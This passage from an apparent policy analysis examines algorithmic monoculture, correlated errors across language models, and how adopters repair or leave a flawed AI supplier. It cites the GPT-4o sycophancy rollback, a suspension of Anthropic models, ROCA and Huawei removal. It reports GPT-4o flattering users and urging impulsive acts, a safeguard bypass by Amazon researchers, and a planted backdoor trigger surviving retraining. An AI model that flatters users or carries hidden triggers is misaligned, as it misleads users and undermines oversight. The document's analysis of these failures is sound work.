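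The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other models of ranking errors do not. In one common model, Plackett-Luce, it makes no difference whether employers share a ranking.

The loss is often small. In the three-candidate example, raising the algorithm's factor from 2.2 to 2.25 makes sharing the better outcome, at 6.22 for each employer. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples include a loss of about 4 per cent and, with three employers, a fall in value from 0.552 to 0.551. They could also construct cases in which some hires cost more than they produced, turning a total gain into a loss.

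Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, generalised the model and found that the best possible total is never more than twice what employers achieve by choosing for themselves. They call this close to optimal, but that description is generous because the limit allows a loss of up to half the best possible total, though only in the worst case.

The theorem applies to rivals who choose from the same pool. Two ministries that sort their own patients' letters are not rivals, so one ministry's use of a model doesn't make the model less accurate for the other. The theorem could apply if both used the model to recruit from the same small group of foreign doctors.

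### Errors that rival models have in common

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

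If yes-or-no mistakes were equally correlated, a second model would be a weak check on the first. Two models that each err on 5 per cent of cases would err together on about 3.9 per cent, so the second would catch only about a fifth of the first's mistakes, compared with 95 per cent if their errors were independent.

Spiro's correlation probably overstates how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would vary only with the outcomes. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

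*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes a broader criticism of such measurements. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose half the questions are easy and both models get all of those right, while each gets 60 per cent of the hard ones right, with unrelated mistakes. They will then agree on 76 per cent of the questions without sharing any flaw. An analyst who ignores difficulty would mistake the extra eight percentage points for monoculture.

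Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Once they adjusted for question difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

But the same paper shows how adjusting for question difficulty can hide a real monoculture. Analysts usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a flaw that all the models share makes the question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated. The excess agreement appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models. In a separate set of 451 mostly open-weight models, patterns of right and wrong answers clustered by developer, and differences between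 subjects did not explain the clusters. The researchers concluded that this set contained some monoculture, but they could not determine whether the set of 72 models did.

When two models misread a patient's letter, the patient is equally badly off whether the models share a flaw or the letter was hard. The cause matters to the ministry because an unrelated model may correct errors caused by a shared flaw but will probably struggle with a hard letter too.

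### From similar answers to similar decisions

People can reject or change what a model suggests, so similar answers do not always lead to similar decisions. Spiro tested whether models had influenced Metaculus's human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The group's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the correct answers. After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. But the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

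Programmers show clearer signs of influence, at least in details they don't care about. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Many programs set a "seed", an arbitrary number that lets others reproduce random steps. The share of these programs using 42, already popular as a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9 per cent by May 2026.

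Burtch then compared the wording of the programs with the methods they used. Variable names and routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts became more alike, but the choice of machine-learning methods remained varied. Burtch attributes this to people telling an AI assistant which method they want and letting it fill in the rest. However, contests with more AI-written code also had somewhat more similar methods by one of Burtch's two measures. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something different, whereas a ministry's programmers may accept whatever works. A shared seed is harmless, but if an assistant repeatedly suggested the same insecure setting, thousands of programs could acquire the same weakness even though their owners had never adopted a common system.

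Prices and capacity limits can also break up a shared preference. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, agents using OpenAI's models sent up to 38 of their 50 requests to the same carrier. That carrier was also the most common first choice among agents using Anthropic's and Google's models.

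The favoured carrier could not serve everyone. Its price rose, and the loads it turned away went to the agents' second and third choices. Agents then tried cheaper, unrated carriers, which began to earn ratings. When the researchers displayed each carrier's remaining capacity, concentration fell by a third and the shippers' gains from trade doubled. Splitting the agents among the three companies' models had no clearly detectable effect.

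The simulation leaves out much of a real freight market, and its service quality scores affect only what the agents see, not whether deliveries succeed. Still, it suggests that concentration depends on market rules as well as on the models. Many public services have no comparable mechanism. If ten hospitals use the same model and it overlooks a symptom, no shortage or price rise pushes any of them towards a different answer.

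### Whether monoculture shuts more people out

Many critics of monoculture worry that every institution could reject the same person. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes such exclusion more common. Raghavan takes the subject seriously, having also co-written the 2021 theorem.

Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs. If employers fill every job, ten people go without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Even under a shared ranking, an applicant rejected by one employer can still be hired by another, because the runner-up moves to the top of the ranking after the first choice takes a job elsewhere.

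Monoculture could still change who those ten people are. Facing 90 different algorithms is not necessarily safer for a minority group than facing one. The 90 are unlikely all to rank its members last, but people can miss out without coming last in any ranking. Someone whom all 90 algorithms rank second could lose every job to a different first choice. With three candidates, two employers and completely random rankings, any given candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out either way (2 of the 6 possible shared rankings, or 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones). Under other assumptions, Hedden and Raghavan find that either arrangement can be more likely to exclude a whole group.

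They also question whether a shared algorithm would reject the same people every year, because a reasonable one would respond to new qualifications and recent work. They see an advantage in having one algorithm to inspect, since discrimination is easier to trace to a single ranking than to the interaction of many rankings.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms of equal accuracy bring more information to the market and make employers more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidate. Employers could in theory keep this benefit by combining the algorithms into one, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

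Their argument about numbers is convincing where the supply of jobs is fixed, but many decisions that governments might give to AI have no such limit. If a hospital's model wrongly classifies a patient as healthy, nobody else gains a diagnosis, and a second opinion from a hospital with the same model may repeat the mistake. Cohen and colleagues likewise stress that someone who applies to several institutions with similar models may in effect get only one try.

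The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues instead that people screened out by a shared system could reasonably object to it if an easy change, such as adding some randomness to each employer's screening, would let more applicants reach a human reader. Hedden and Raghavan reply that having an application read is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job.

### Flaws that pass to derivatives

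A model adapted from another may keep the original's flaw, lose it or gain a new one. In 2017, researchers at New York University hid a trigger in a model that recognised American road signs, then retrained its final layers for Swedish signs. The trigger still cut accuracy by about 25 per cent on average when it appeared. This shows that a flaw can survive adaptation, but not how often ordinary flaws do, because the researchers planted this one deliberately and left most of the model unchanged.

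The clustering that Jo and colleagues found among open-weight models is consistent with the idea that related models fail in similar ways. But the clusters also reflect shared contributors and development methods, so they can't show that a particular mistake came from a common parent model. Bommasani and colleagues' experiments suggest that how similarly derived models fail depends partly on how adopters adapt the parent. None of this evidence lets an adopter reliably estimate what percentage of the parent's flaws its own model will inherit.

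Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, explain why inherited flaws are hard to trace. A product may combine one company's model, another's data and a third's fine-tuning, often with little documentation of who relied on whom. Developers also train models on the output of other models, so a flaw can pass between two models that share no parameters. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains lack the separable parts and spare suppliers that help other industries isolate a failure. Their paper analyses how these chains work but does not measure how often flaws spread through them.

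Most new derivatives on Hugging Face now come from the Qwen family, which contains many models of different sizes and ages. A flaw in one of these models may not be present in the others, so the family's share of new derivatives is only a rough upper limit on how far that flaw could spread through derived models.

### Measuring the overlap

The ministry can get a better estimate by testing models on the same letters. Suppose it gives 1,000 past referral letters, with known correct departments, to its present application and to a model it hopes to use as a check. Each sends 50 letters to the wrong department. If their errors were unrelated, both would misdirect the same letter about 2.5 times (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they do so 20 times, the ratio of actual to expected shared errors is 8, and the second model misses 20 of the first one's 50 mistakes.

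Staff should then read those 20 letters. If experienced clerks also find them confusing, the letters may need a clearer form. If the clerks sort them easily, the two models probably share a weakness, and the ministry could test a model from another family on the same letters. It should choose the replacement based on those results, since models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

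## Getting a known flaw corrected

Suppose the health ministry's staff find that its application misdirects some letters because the model misreads a common abbreviation. They understand the flaw, but who can correct it depends on who holds the model. A correction could come by three routes.

| Route | Who decides | How fast it can go | Who must retest | What stays unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
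| Developer changes a hosted model | The developer, sometimes under a government's orders | Hours or days once a correction exists | The developer, then every adopter | Harm from earlier answers, and fine-tuned versions that the change does not reach |
| Developer publishes new open weights | The developer publishes, and each adopter chooses whether to install | Days for some adopters, years for others | Every adopter that installs them | Every copy whose owner does not update |
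| Adopter repairs its own copy | The adopter | Hours for a filter, weeks for fine-tuning | The adopter | Everyone else's copies |

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with people too readily. It flattered users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

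- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the problem.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

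ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything to get the repair. The repair was fast partly because OpenAI still had an earlier version that worked. If every version had shared the flaw, OpenAI would have had to train a new one.

The fault had spread as quickly as the repair. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, none of the checks before release measured excessive agreement, and OpenAI went ahead because people in a small trial liked the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. An organisation whose staff noticed odd answers that weekend would have had to guess the reason.

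OpenAI initially said that several changes had each looked useful alone but did harm together. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Restoring the old version presumably removed the useful changes along with the harmful ones. It also could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

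The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models shows that a government can also force a developer to act. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States (quoted in News Times, 2026). Anthropic could not check nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer that day but kept its other models available.

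The US government and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was justified. According to Anthropic, it followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other companies' models already offered the abilities in question. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

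Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a congressional committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He declined to confirm or deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He also said that this kind of letter, unlike a licence decision, does not need formal approval from other departments.

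Outsiders have had little evidence to settle the technical dispute. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it is unclear whether any third party had checked the Amazon findings. Rasser mentions an earlier quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon that some people might see as the real motive, but argues that the process was inadequate even if the government's technical case was sound.

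The legal grounds are also in dispute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. Export rules normally apply when a company hands over technology such as source code, but people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its parameters or code. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on many of these answers, so access gives away some of the technology. The essay argues that this would probably not be enough, because the same rules do not treat other software that way. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

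### The terms of return

The department began to relax the order on 26 June. According to Fortune (2026), it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and that this stopped the Amazon researchers' method in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised to give the American government early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, to provide staff and computing power for testing them, and to tell the government promptly about significant weaknesses.

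The service customers got back was slightly different. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. If the ministry's programmers had relied on Fable 5, they would have had to retest their work with the new classifier and check that Opus 4.8's answers to blocked requests were good enough.

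Customers also had work to do during the 18 days without the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, recommends tracing indirect uses of the models as well as direct ones. A supplier's product might use a suspended model under another name or as a fallback. The firm also advises checking data rules, promises to customers and validation procedures before switching to another model. A ministry that skipped these checks might find that a supplier had already moved patients' letters to a model the ministry had not tested.

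### What say foreign adopters had

No published account describes foreign adopters taking part in these decisions. The letter went to Anthropic, and the company worked out the repair with the American government and partners including Amazon. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, domestic and foreign.

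Foreign governments may have pressed their case privately. If the American assessment was right, the shutdown also protected hospitals and banks abroad from attackers, but foreigners could not test that assessment. An opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Mint took the order as a sign that the United States now treats models as strategic assets, much as it already treated chips.

The same thing could happen again. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the government's new, voluntary process for sharing models before release. Rasser proposes a permanent review agency with legal powers to impose proportionate remedies, and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. This might give allied governments some influence, but a country outside the alliance would probably still learn of a suspension when its applications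 stopped working.

### Why old open weights stay in use

The United States could not have suspended an open-weight model in this way, because the developer cannot recall copies that adopters already hold. It can remove its own download page and attach a new licence to later versions, but it cannot disable copies on other people's machines and usually has no list of who holds them. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them after publication.

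This protects an adopter from a sudden shutdown but leaves it to arrange its own updates. When the developer publishes corrected weights, the ministry has to hear about them, download them, train a new adapter to fit them, test the result and replace the old model. At the costs assumed earlier, re-tuning would cost 500,000 and retesting the four applications on its open-weight derivative would cost 150,000 each, for a total of 1.1 million. The ministry might reasonably decide that correcting a minor flaw is not worth the money.

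Suppose that each month a tenth of the adopters who still have the old version install the new one. The share left after n months is 0.9ⁿ:

- After 6 months, 53 per cent still have the flaw.
- After 12 months, 28 per cent do.
- After 24 months, 8 per cent do.

Of 1,000 initial adopters, 282 would still be unrepaired after a year, and the combined exposure of all 1,000 during that year would be about 7,200 months. If a hosted model had the same flaw and its developer took a month to correct it, the combined exposure for 1,000 adopters would be 1,000 months.

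The share of adopters who still have the flaw depends heavily on how quickly they update. If a fifth of those who still had it updated each month, only 7 per cent would have it after a year. But some copies have no one looking after them. If 20 per cent of adopters never update and the others update at a rate of a tenth a month, 43 per cent still have the flaw after a year. The correction can even leave those who don't update worse off, because an attacker can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw.

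### Repairs that adopters make themselves

The ministry can sometimes correct a flaw without waiting for the developer. The fastest repairs change what surrounds the model and leave the model itself unchanged. The ministry's programmers could write a small program that spells out the abbreviation before a letter reaches the model, or one that sends every letter containing the abbreviation to a clerk. Either might take a day, and both also work with a hosted model. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's instructions on 27 April was a repair of this kind, and it gave the company time to carry out the full withdrawal.

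Such repairs cover only the cases staff thought of. If a doctor puts full stops in the abbreviation, their patients' letters might still go to the wrong department.

The ministry can also fine-tune its open-weight derivative on letters that contain the abbreviation. It chooses the timing and decides what counts as a successful repair. However, fine-tuning can disturb other behaviour, so the ministry has to retest everything that uses the derivative, including applications that never had the fault. The correction also applies only to the ministry's own copy, so when the developer publishes its next version, the ministry has to check for the flaw and, if it remains, train the correction again. After several years of private repairs, adopting the next version may take a lot of work.

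Other adopters get nothing from this work unless the ministry publishes what it found. A description of the fault and a few test letters, with patients' details removed, would let them check their own systems.

### ROCA, a flaw in a certified chip library

In 2017, a flaw came to light in chips from the German company Infineon, including those in Estonia's identity cards. The case shows how repair works when a design is in use almost everywhere and its maker cannot update every copy.

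Each card holds a secret key, which its owner uses to log in to online services and sign documents, and a matching public key, which others use to check the signature. In RSA, a common method, the chip picks two very large prime numbers and multiplies them. The product is public, and the method is safe as long as no one can work back to the two primes. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software library sped up the search by producing only primes that fit a pattern. An attacker who knew the pattern had far fewer possibilities to try.

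Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the repair, estimated that breaking one card's key would take a single processor about 140 years and use roughly $1,000 of electricity. With 10,000 processors, it would take about five days.

The flaw became known as ROCA, short for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack". It had been in certified products since at least 2012, according to *Public disclosure*, a notice by CRoCS, the research group that reported the flaw. In a presentation on the case, Ansper (2017) concluded that certification does not show that a product is secure against all threats. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the number of affected chips at one billion or more. They were in passports, driving licences, access cards and computers, and in identity documents from Slovakia to Brazil.

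*ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) draws on interviews with 41 Estonian experts who dealt with the case. They said that the Czech researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, but that Estonia did not find out until 30 August, when the researchers passed on the news through personal contacts. The researchers planned to publish two months later. Austria had warned other European countries, but in such general terms that Estonian experts did not see the warning's relevance.

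Some interviewees thought Estonia was too small a customer for the company to notice how much the country relied on the cards. Another explanation was that Infineon kept the matter quiet until it had a fix, since early publicity would have helped attackers and damaged its reputation. The interviews give only the Estonian side. Whatever the reason, Estonia had about nine weeks to prepare instead of the eight months it might have had.

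### How Estonia repaired its identity cards

The flaw affected about 800,000 ID cards in Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people who used the cards for services ranging from tax returns to health records. The government told the public within a week. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) explains that the government also restricted access to the database of public keys, because an attacker needed a card's public key to begin.

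Cybernetica estimated that replacing the cards would take at least a year. The engineers instead used elliptic-curve cryptography, a second method of making keys that the chips already contained and the flaw did not affect. An update made each card create a new key by this method and stop using the old one. The faulty library stayed on the chip, but the cards no longer relied on it.

Estonia could do this because of choices it had made years earlier for other reasons. People could already update a card from a home computer with a card reader, through a system the authorities had used to replace wrongly coded certificates. A certificate is the electronic record that ties a key to its owner. Mobile-ID, a parallel system for phones, had already moved to elliptic curves, so most of the software that checked signatures could handle the new keys. Engineers still had to change the card drivers,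 many service providers' websites and the tool for encrypting files.

The law also let Estonia block misuse at once while giving people months to renew their certificates. Riigi Teataja's *Electronic Identification and Trust Services for Electronic Transactions Act* (2016) requires the company that issues certificates to suspend them when certain authorities ask. Any signature made during a suspension is invalid, but the company can restore the certificate afterwards. Other affected countries revoked their certificates, which ended them permanently.

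Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees complained that neither Estonian nor European rules dealt properly with a serious weakness that no one had yet exploited, and that no formal rule settled who should take charge. The Information System Authority led the work because it had the most expertise, though its own managers discussed whether it was the right body.

The update came out on 25 October, and the police authority that issues the cards suspended the certificates on 760,000 of them from 3 November. There had been no time to test the renewal process, and the system could not handle the demand. Postimees' *ID-card certificates to be suspended tonight* reported that the authorities reserved remote updates that weekend for 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, such as doctors.

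Owners had renewed only 40,000 cards by the eve of the suspension. By 6 November they had renewed 120,000, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated*. By the end of March 2018 the total was 494,000, or 95 per cent of the cards used electronically, according to the authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The government then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards, most of them unused online for a year. The authority knew of no one who had exploited the flaw.

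These figures allow a rough check on the assumption that a tenth of adopters update each month. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Half of the suspended ID-cards have been renewed* (2017) gives a count of 352,000 renewed cards for 22 December, which leaves about 448,000 of the 800,000. By the end of March about 306,000 were left, so owners had renewed roughly 11 per cent of the remaining cards each month. But among cards recently used online, the number left fell from about 220,000 to 30,000, or by nearly half each month. People who needed to use their cards renewed them because the old certificates no longer worked. An old open-weight model keeps working after its developer publishes a better one, so its adopters don't face that pressure.

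Hopkins and colleagues divide responses to a harm into recourse (halting it), repair (correcting it), reparation (compensating for it) and prevention. Estonia's suspension was recourse and its new keys were repair. It also sought reparation by bringing claims against Gemalto, the cards' supplier, for withholding information. The ministry could plan for recourse separately from repair by naming an official who can suspend a single application and having clerks take over its letters until the correction is ready.

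### Whether one correction serves everyone

Supporters argue that common designs are easier to repair because finding and correcting a flaw costs about the same for ten users as for ten thousand. If a developer with 1,000 adopters spends 3 million on a correction, that comes to 3,000 per adopter. An adopter that had built its own design instead would have to pay the whole 3 million or leave the flaw uncorrected.

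ROCA supports the part of this argument about finding flaws. One team studied a single library, and its results applied to a billion chips. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec 2017) reports that the faulty keys also had a fingerprint that an ordinary laptop could recognise in microseconds. Any owner could therefore check a large collection of keys quickly. If those chips had used a hundred different libraries, researchers might never have looked at most of them.

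To repair the flaw, Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and others each issued their own updates and instructions, and Estonia devised a solution that depended on its chips, its citizens' card readers and its laws. A country with the same faulty chip but no way to update cards remotely could not simply copy Estonia's solution.

Hosted models come much closer to a single correction for everyone, but adopters must still do some of the work separately. If a correction changes the model behind the ministry's 28 unmodified applications, fully retesting them at 150,000 each would cost 4.2 million, more than the developer spent on the correction in the example above. The ministry would probably test a few of the riskiest and accept some uncertainty about the rest. Ministries that do similar work could reduce the cost by sharing test letters.

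A correction can also help most users but hurt some. The new Fable 5 classifier made misuse harder but routine programming more frustrating. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality cannot suit 500 million people. A developer could let adopters stay on the old version while they test the new one. This seems sensible for an ordinary fault, but with a security flaw, the adopters who need the most time to test would stay exposed the longest.

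The developer also decides which flaws to correct first. It will probably correct a fault that affects millions of English speakers before it corrects the model's misreading of an abbreviation in one small country's language. A local supplier with fewer customers might correct the misreading sooner, if it had the skill.

So the argument holds well for finding flaws, and for installing corrections where the developer controls every copy. But a developer that can repair every adopter's system in a day could also damage them all just as quickly, or a government could order it to withdraw them.

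### Reporting a flaw from abroad

A flaw can be corrected only after someone able to fix it learns of it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security weaknesses, where researchers can submit possible ways around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The announcement mentions no nationality requirement, so researchers abroad can presumably take part. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor the most important reporting channels day and night.

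The programme is for attacks, and so is the scale of severity that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its four criteria are:

- how far the weakness takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others could discover it

A common scale should help developers and governments agree on which reports are urgent. But a model that misreads an abbreviation in referral letters would score close to zero on the first three criteria, even if it delayed a cancer patient's treatment. The ministry would have to rely on ordinary customer support or whatever its contract provides.

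Many more people can give ratings, since any ChatGPT user can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But ratings record whether someone liked an answer, and a person the model wrongly reassured may well like it. A thumbs-down also does not oblige anyone to investigate or reply.

Developers also need to warn adopters about flaws. Anthropic promised to notify the American government of significant weaknesses and to share its threat reports with it before publishing them, but the announcement contains no similar promise to other governments. A ministry outside the EU also cannot use the AI Office's complaints procedure.

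Estonia's Information System Authority concluded that the official channels had failed partly because they were designed for incidents that had already done damage, rather than for weaknesses that could do damage later. The ministry's contract could therefore require the developer to tell it about serious flaws that other customers report, before those flaws cause harm, and to name a person who must answer the ministry's own reports by a fixed date. A small country may not win such terms alone. The Estonian authority recommends that governments pool their influence when they buy and certify technology, and several health ministries that use the same model could begin by reporting its faults together.

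## Leaving, or keeping the ability to leave

An adopter may have to leave a design instead of repairing it because its government orders it to, its supplier closes, or a serious flaw stays uncorrected. The removal of Huawei's equipment from American and British telephone networks shows how much a forced exit can cost.

### Removing Huawei from American networks

Congress decided, on national security grounds, to pay smaller American carriers to remove, replace and dispose of equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), the regulator approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion. Carriers at first received about 39.5 per cent of their approved costs (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction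 Pays Off Rip-and-Replace*, 2026) and had to find the rest themselves or wait.

In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the $3.08 billion its Rip and Replace program lacked, and most carriers got a new deadline of 8 May 2026. By mid-June they had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, up from 13 in the December report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The FCC granted 26 extensions in May and four more in June, according to Neenan's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026).

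Delays continued even after full funding. In the latest round of updates, about 35 per cent of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 per cent six months earlier, partly because more buyers were competing for it. Others blamed labour shortages, weather or slow permits. By the end of May the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30 per cent of the estimates, so the final cost is still unknown.

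### Removing Huawei from British networks

Executives from BT and Vodafone told the UK Parliament that in 2020 Huawei supplied about two-thirds of BT's 4G radio network and a third of Vodafone's. That January the government limited Huawei's role in 5G. In July, in *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, it announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and a deadline of the end of 2027 for removing all Huawei equipment from 5G networks.

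Technology Decisions' *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G* reports the minister's estimates that the January limits would cost up to £1 billion and delay 5G by a year, and that the ban on purchases would add as much as £500 million and another year. ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024) puts the total, including the removal, at up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years.

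British operators had to pay for the removal themselves, but they had more than seven years to do it. BT had estimated that the January limits would cost it £500 million, and according to Total Telecom's *BT 2027 deadline for Huawei removal won't increase costs as feared*, the long deadline kept the full ban from costing much more. BT could presumably replace much of the equipment when it was due for renewal anyway, much as the health ministry would save money by switching when a full retest was already due.

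The interim deadlines were harder to meet. According to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), the government sent legal notices to 35 operators in October 2022. It moved the deadline for the network core, the central part that directs calls and data, from January 2023 to the end of that year, because meeting the earlier date could have caused outages for a few operators' customers. BT still missed the new deadline, although over 99 per cent of its core traffic already ran on other companies' equipment. Mobile World Live's *BT set to complete Huawei removal by end March* reports that the remaining Huawei equipment managed customers' data bundles and that BT was still building its replacement.

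By March 2026 BT had removed Huawei from its 5G radio network and most of its 4G network, at a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). Vodafone, which expects to finish by mid-2027, told Data Center Dynamics (*Vodafone's UK rip and replace of Huawei kit going to plan*) that the work had slowed its 5G rollout considerably, because it has to replace the older Huawei equipment at a site before it can add 5G. Outsiders can't easily check operators' compliance. Ofcom said in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it had no list of breaches by operator and that the government department would hold that information. Some Huawei equipment can lawfully stay, because the notices cap its share of full-fibre access networks at 35 per cent.

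Removing Huawei left Britain with fewer suppliers. A former chair of the board that monitored Huawei's equipment told the UK Parliament that the number of radio network suppliers had already fallen from about a dozen to three, and that relying on two was a shaky basis for security. TelecomTV's *Samsung squeezed out of VodafoneThree’s £2bn UK network refresh* describes the market as now close to a duopoly of Ericsson and Nokia.

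The European Union is considering a similar order, with three years to comply. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official* (Huang, 2026) reports that GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, estimates the cost at up to $46 billion, roughly three times the European Commission's figure. Mediasat's *Відмова від Huawei обійдеться операторам ЄС утричі дорожче, ніж рахував Брюссель* (2026) explains that the Commission counted only mobile networks. This explains only part of the gap, because the association's estimate for mobile networks alone is €16–22 billion, compared with the Commission's €10–13 billion. Operators commissioned the higher estimate, and critics object that it includes equipment the operators would have replaced anyway.

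The association also expects mobile network equipment to cost 24 per cent more once the Chinese suppliers have gone. AI adopters could face a similar price rise if a government banned one popular model, because all its customers would turn to the remaining suppliers at once. This could happen even though they have no equipment on masts to replace and may need only a day to redirect a basic application.

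### A second supplier in working order

An adopter can keep a second supplier ready. A ministry doing this would adapt its prompts to a rival's model, test them, and send the rival a small share of real work so that staff notice when something stops working. The ministry could then carry on if its main supplier failed, and its threat to leave would be believable.

At an assumed 10 per cent of the ministry's annual fee, a second supplier costs 1 million a year. Having one would not save the full 14.9 million cost of an unprepared switch, because staff would still need retraining and the ministry would probably still want to run both systems side by side for a time. If preparation covers only the retesting and re-tuning, it saves 7.5 million, and the ministry would have to expect a forced switch every seven or eight years to justify the expense on savings alone. If it did save the full 14.9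 million, one switch about every 15 years would be enough.

The assumed 1 million also would not keep all 40 applications ready, because a full retest costs 150,000 and the money would pay for only six a year. The ministry could therefore prepare only the applications that must not stop, such as the one that ranks patients by urgency, and accept a delay in the rest. This saves little money but lets urgent work continue. If the ministry receives 500,000 referral letters a year, an 18-day shutdown like the one in June 2026 would leave clerks with about 25,000 letters to sort by hand.

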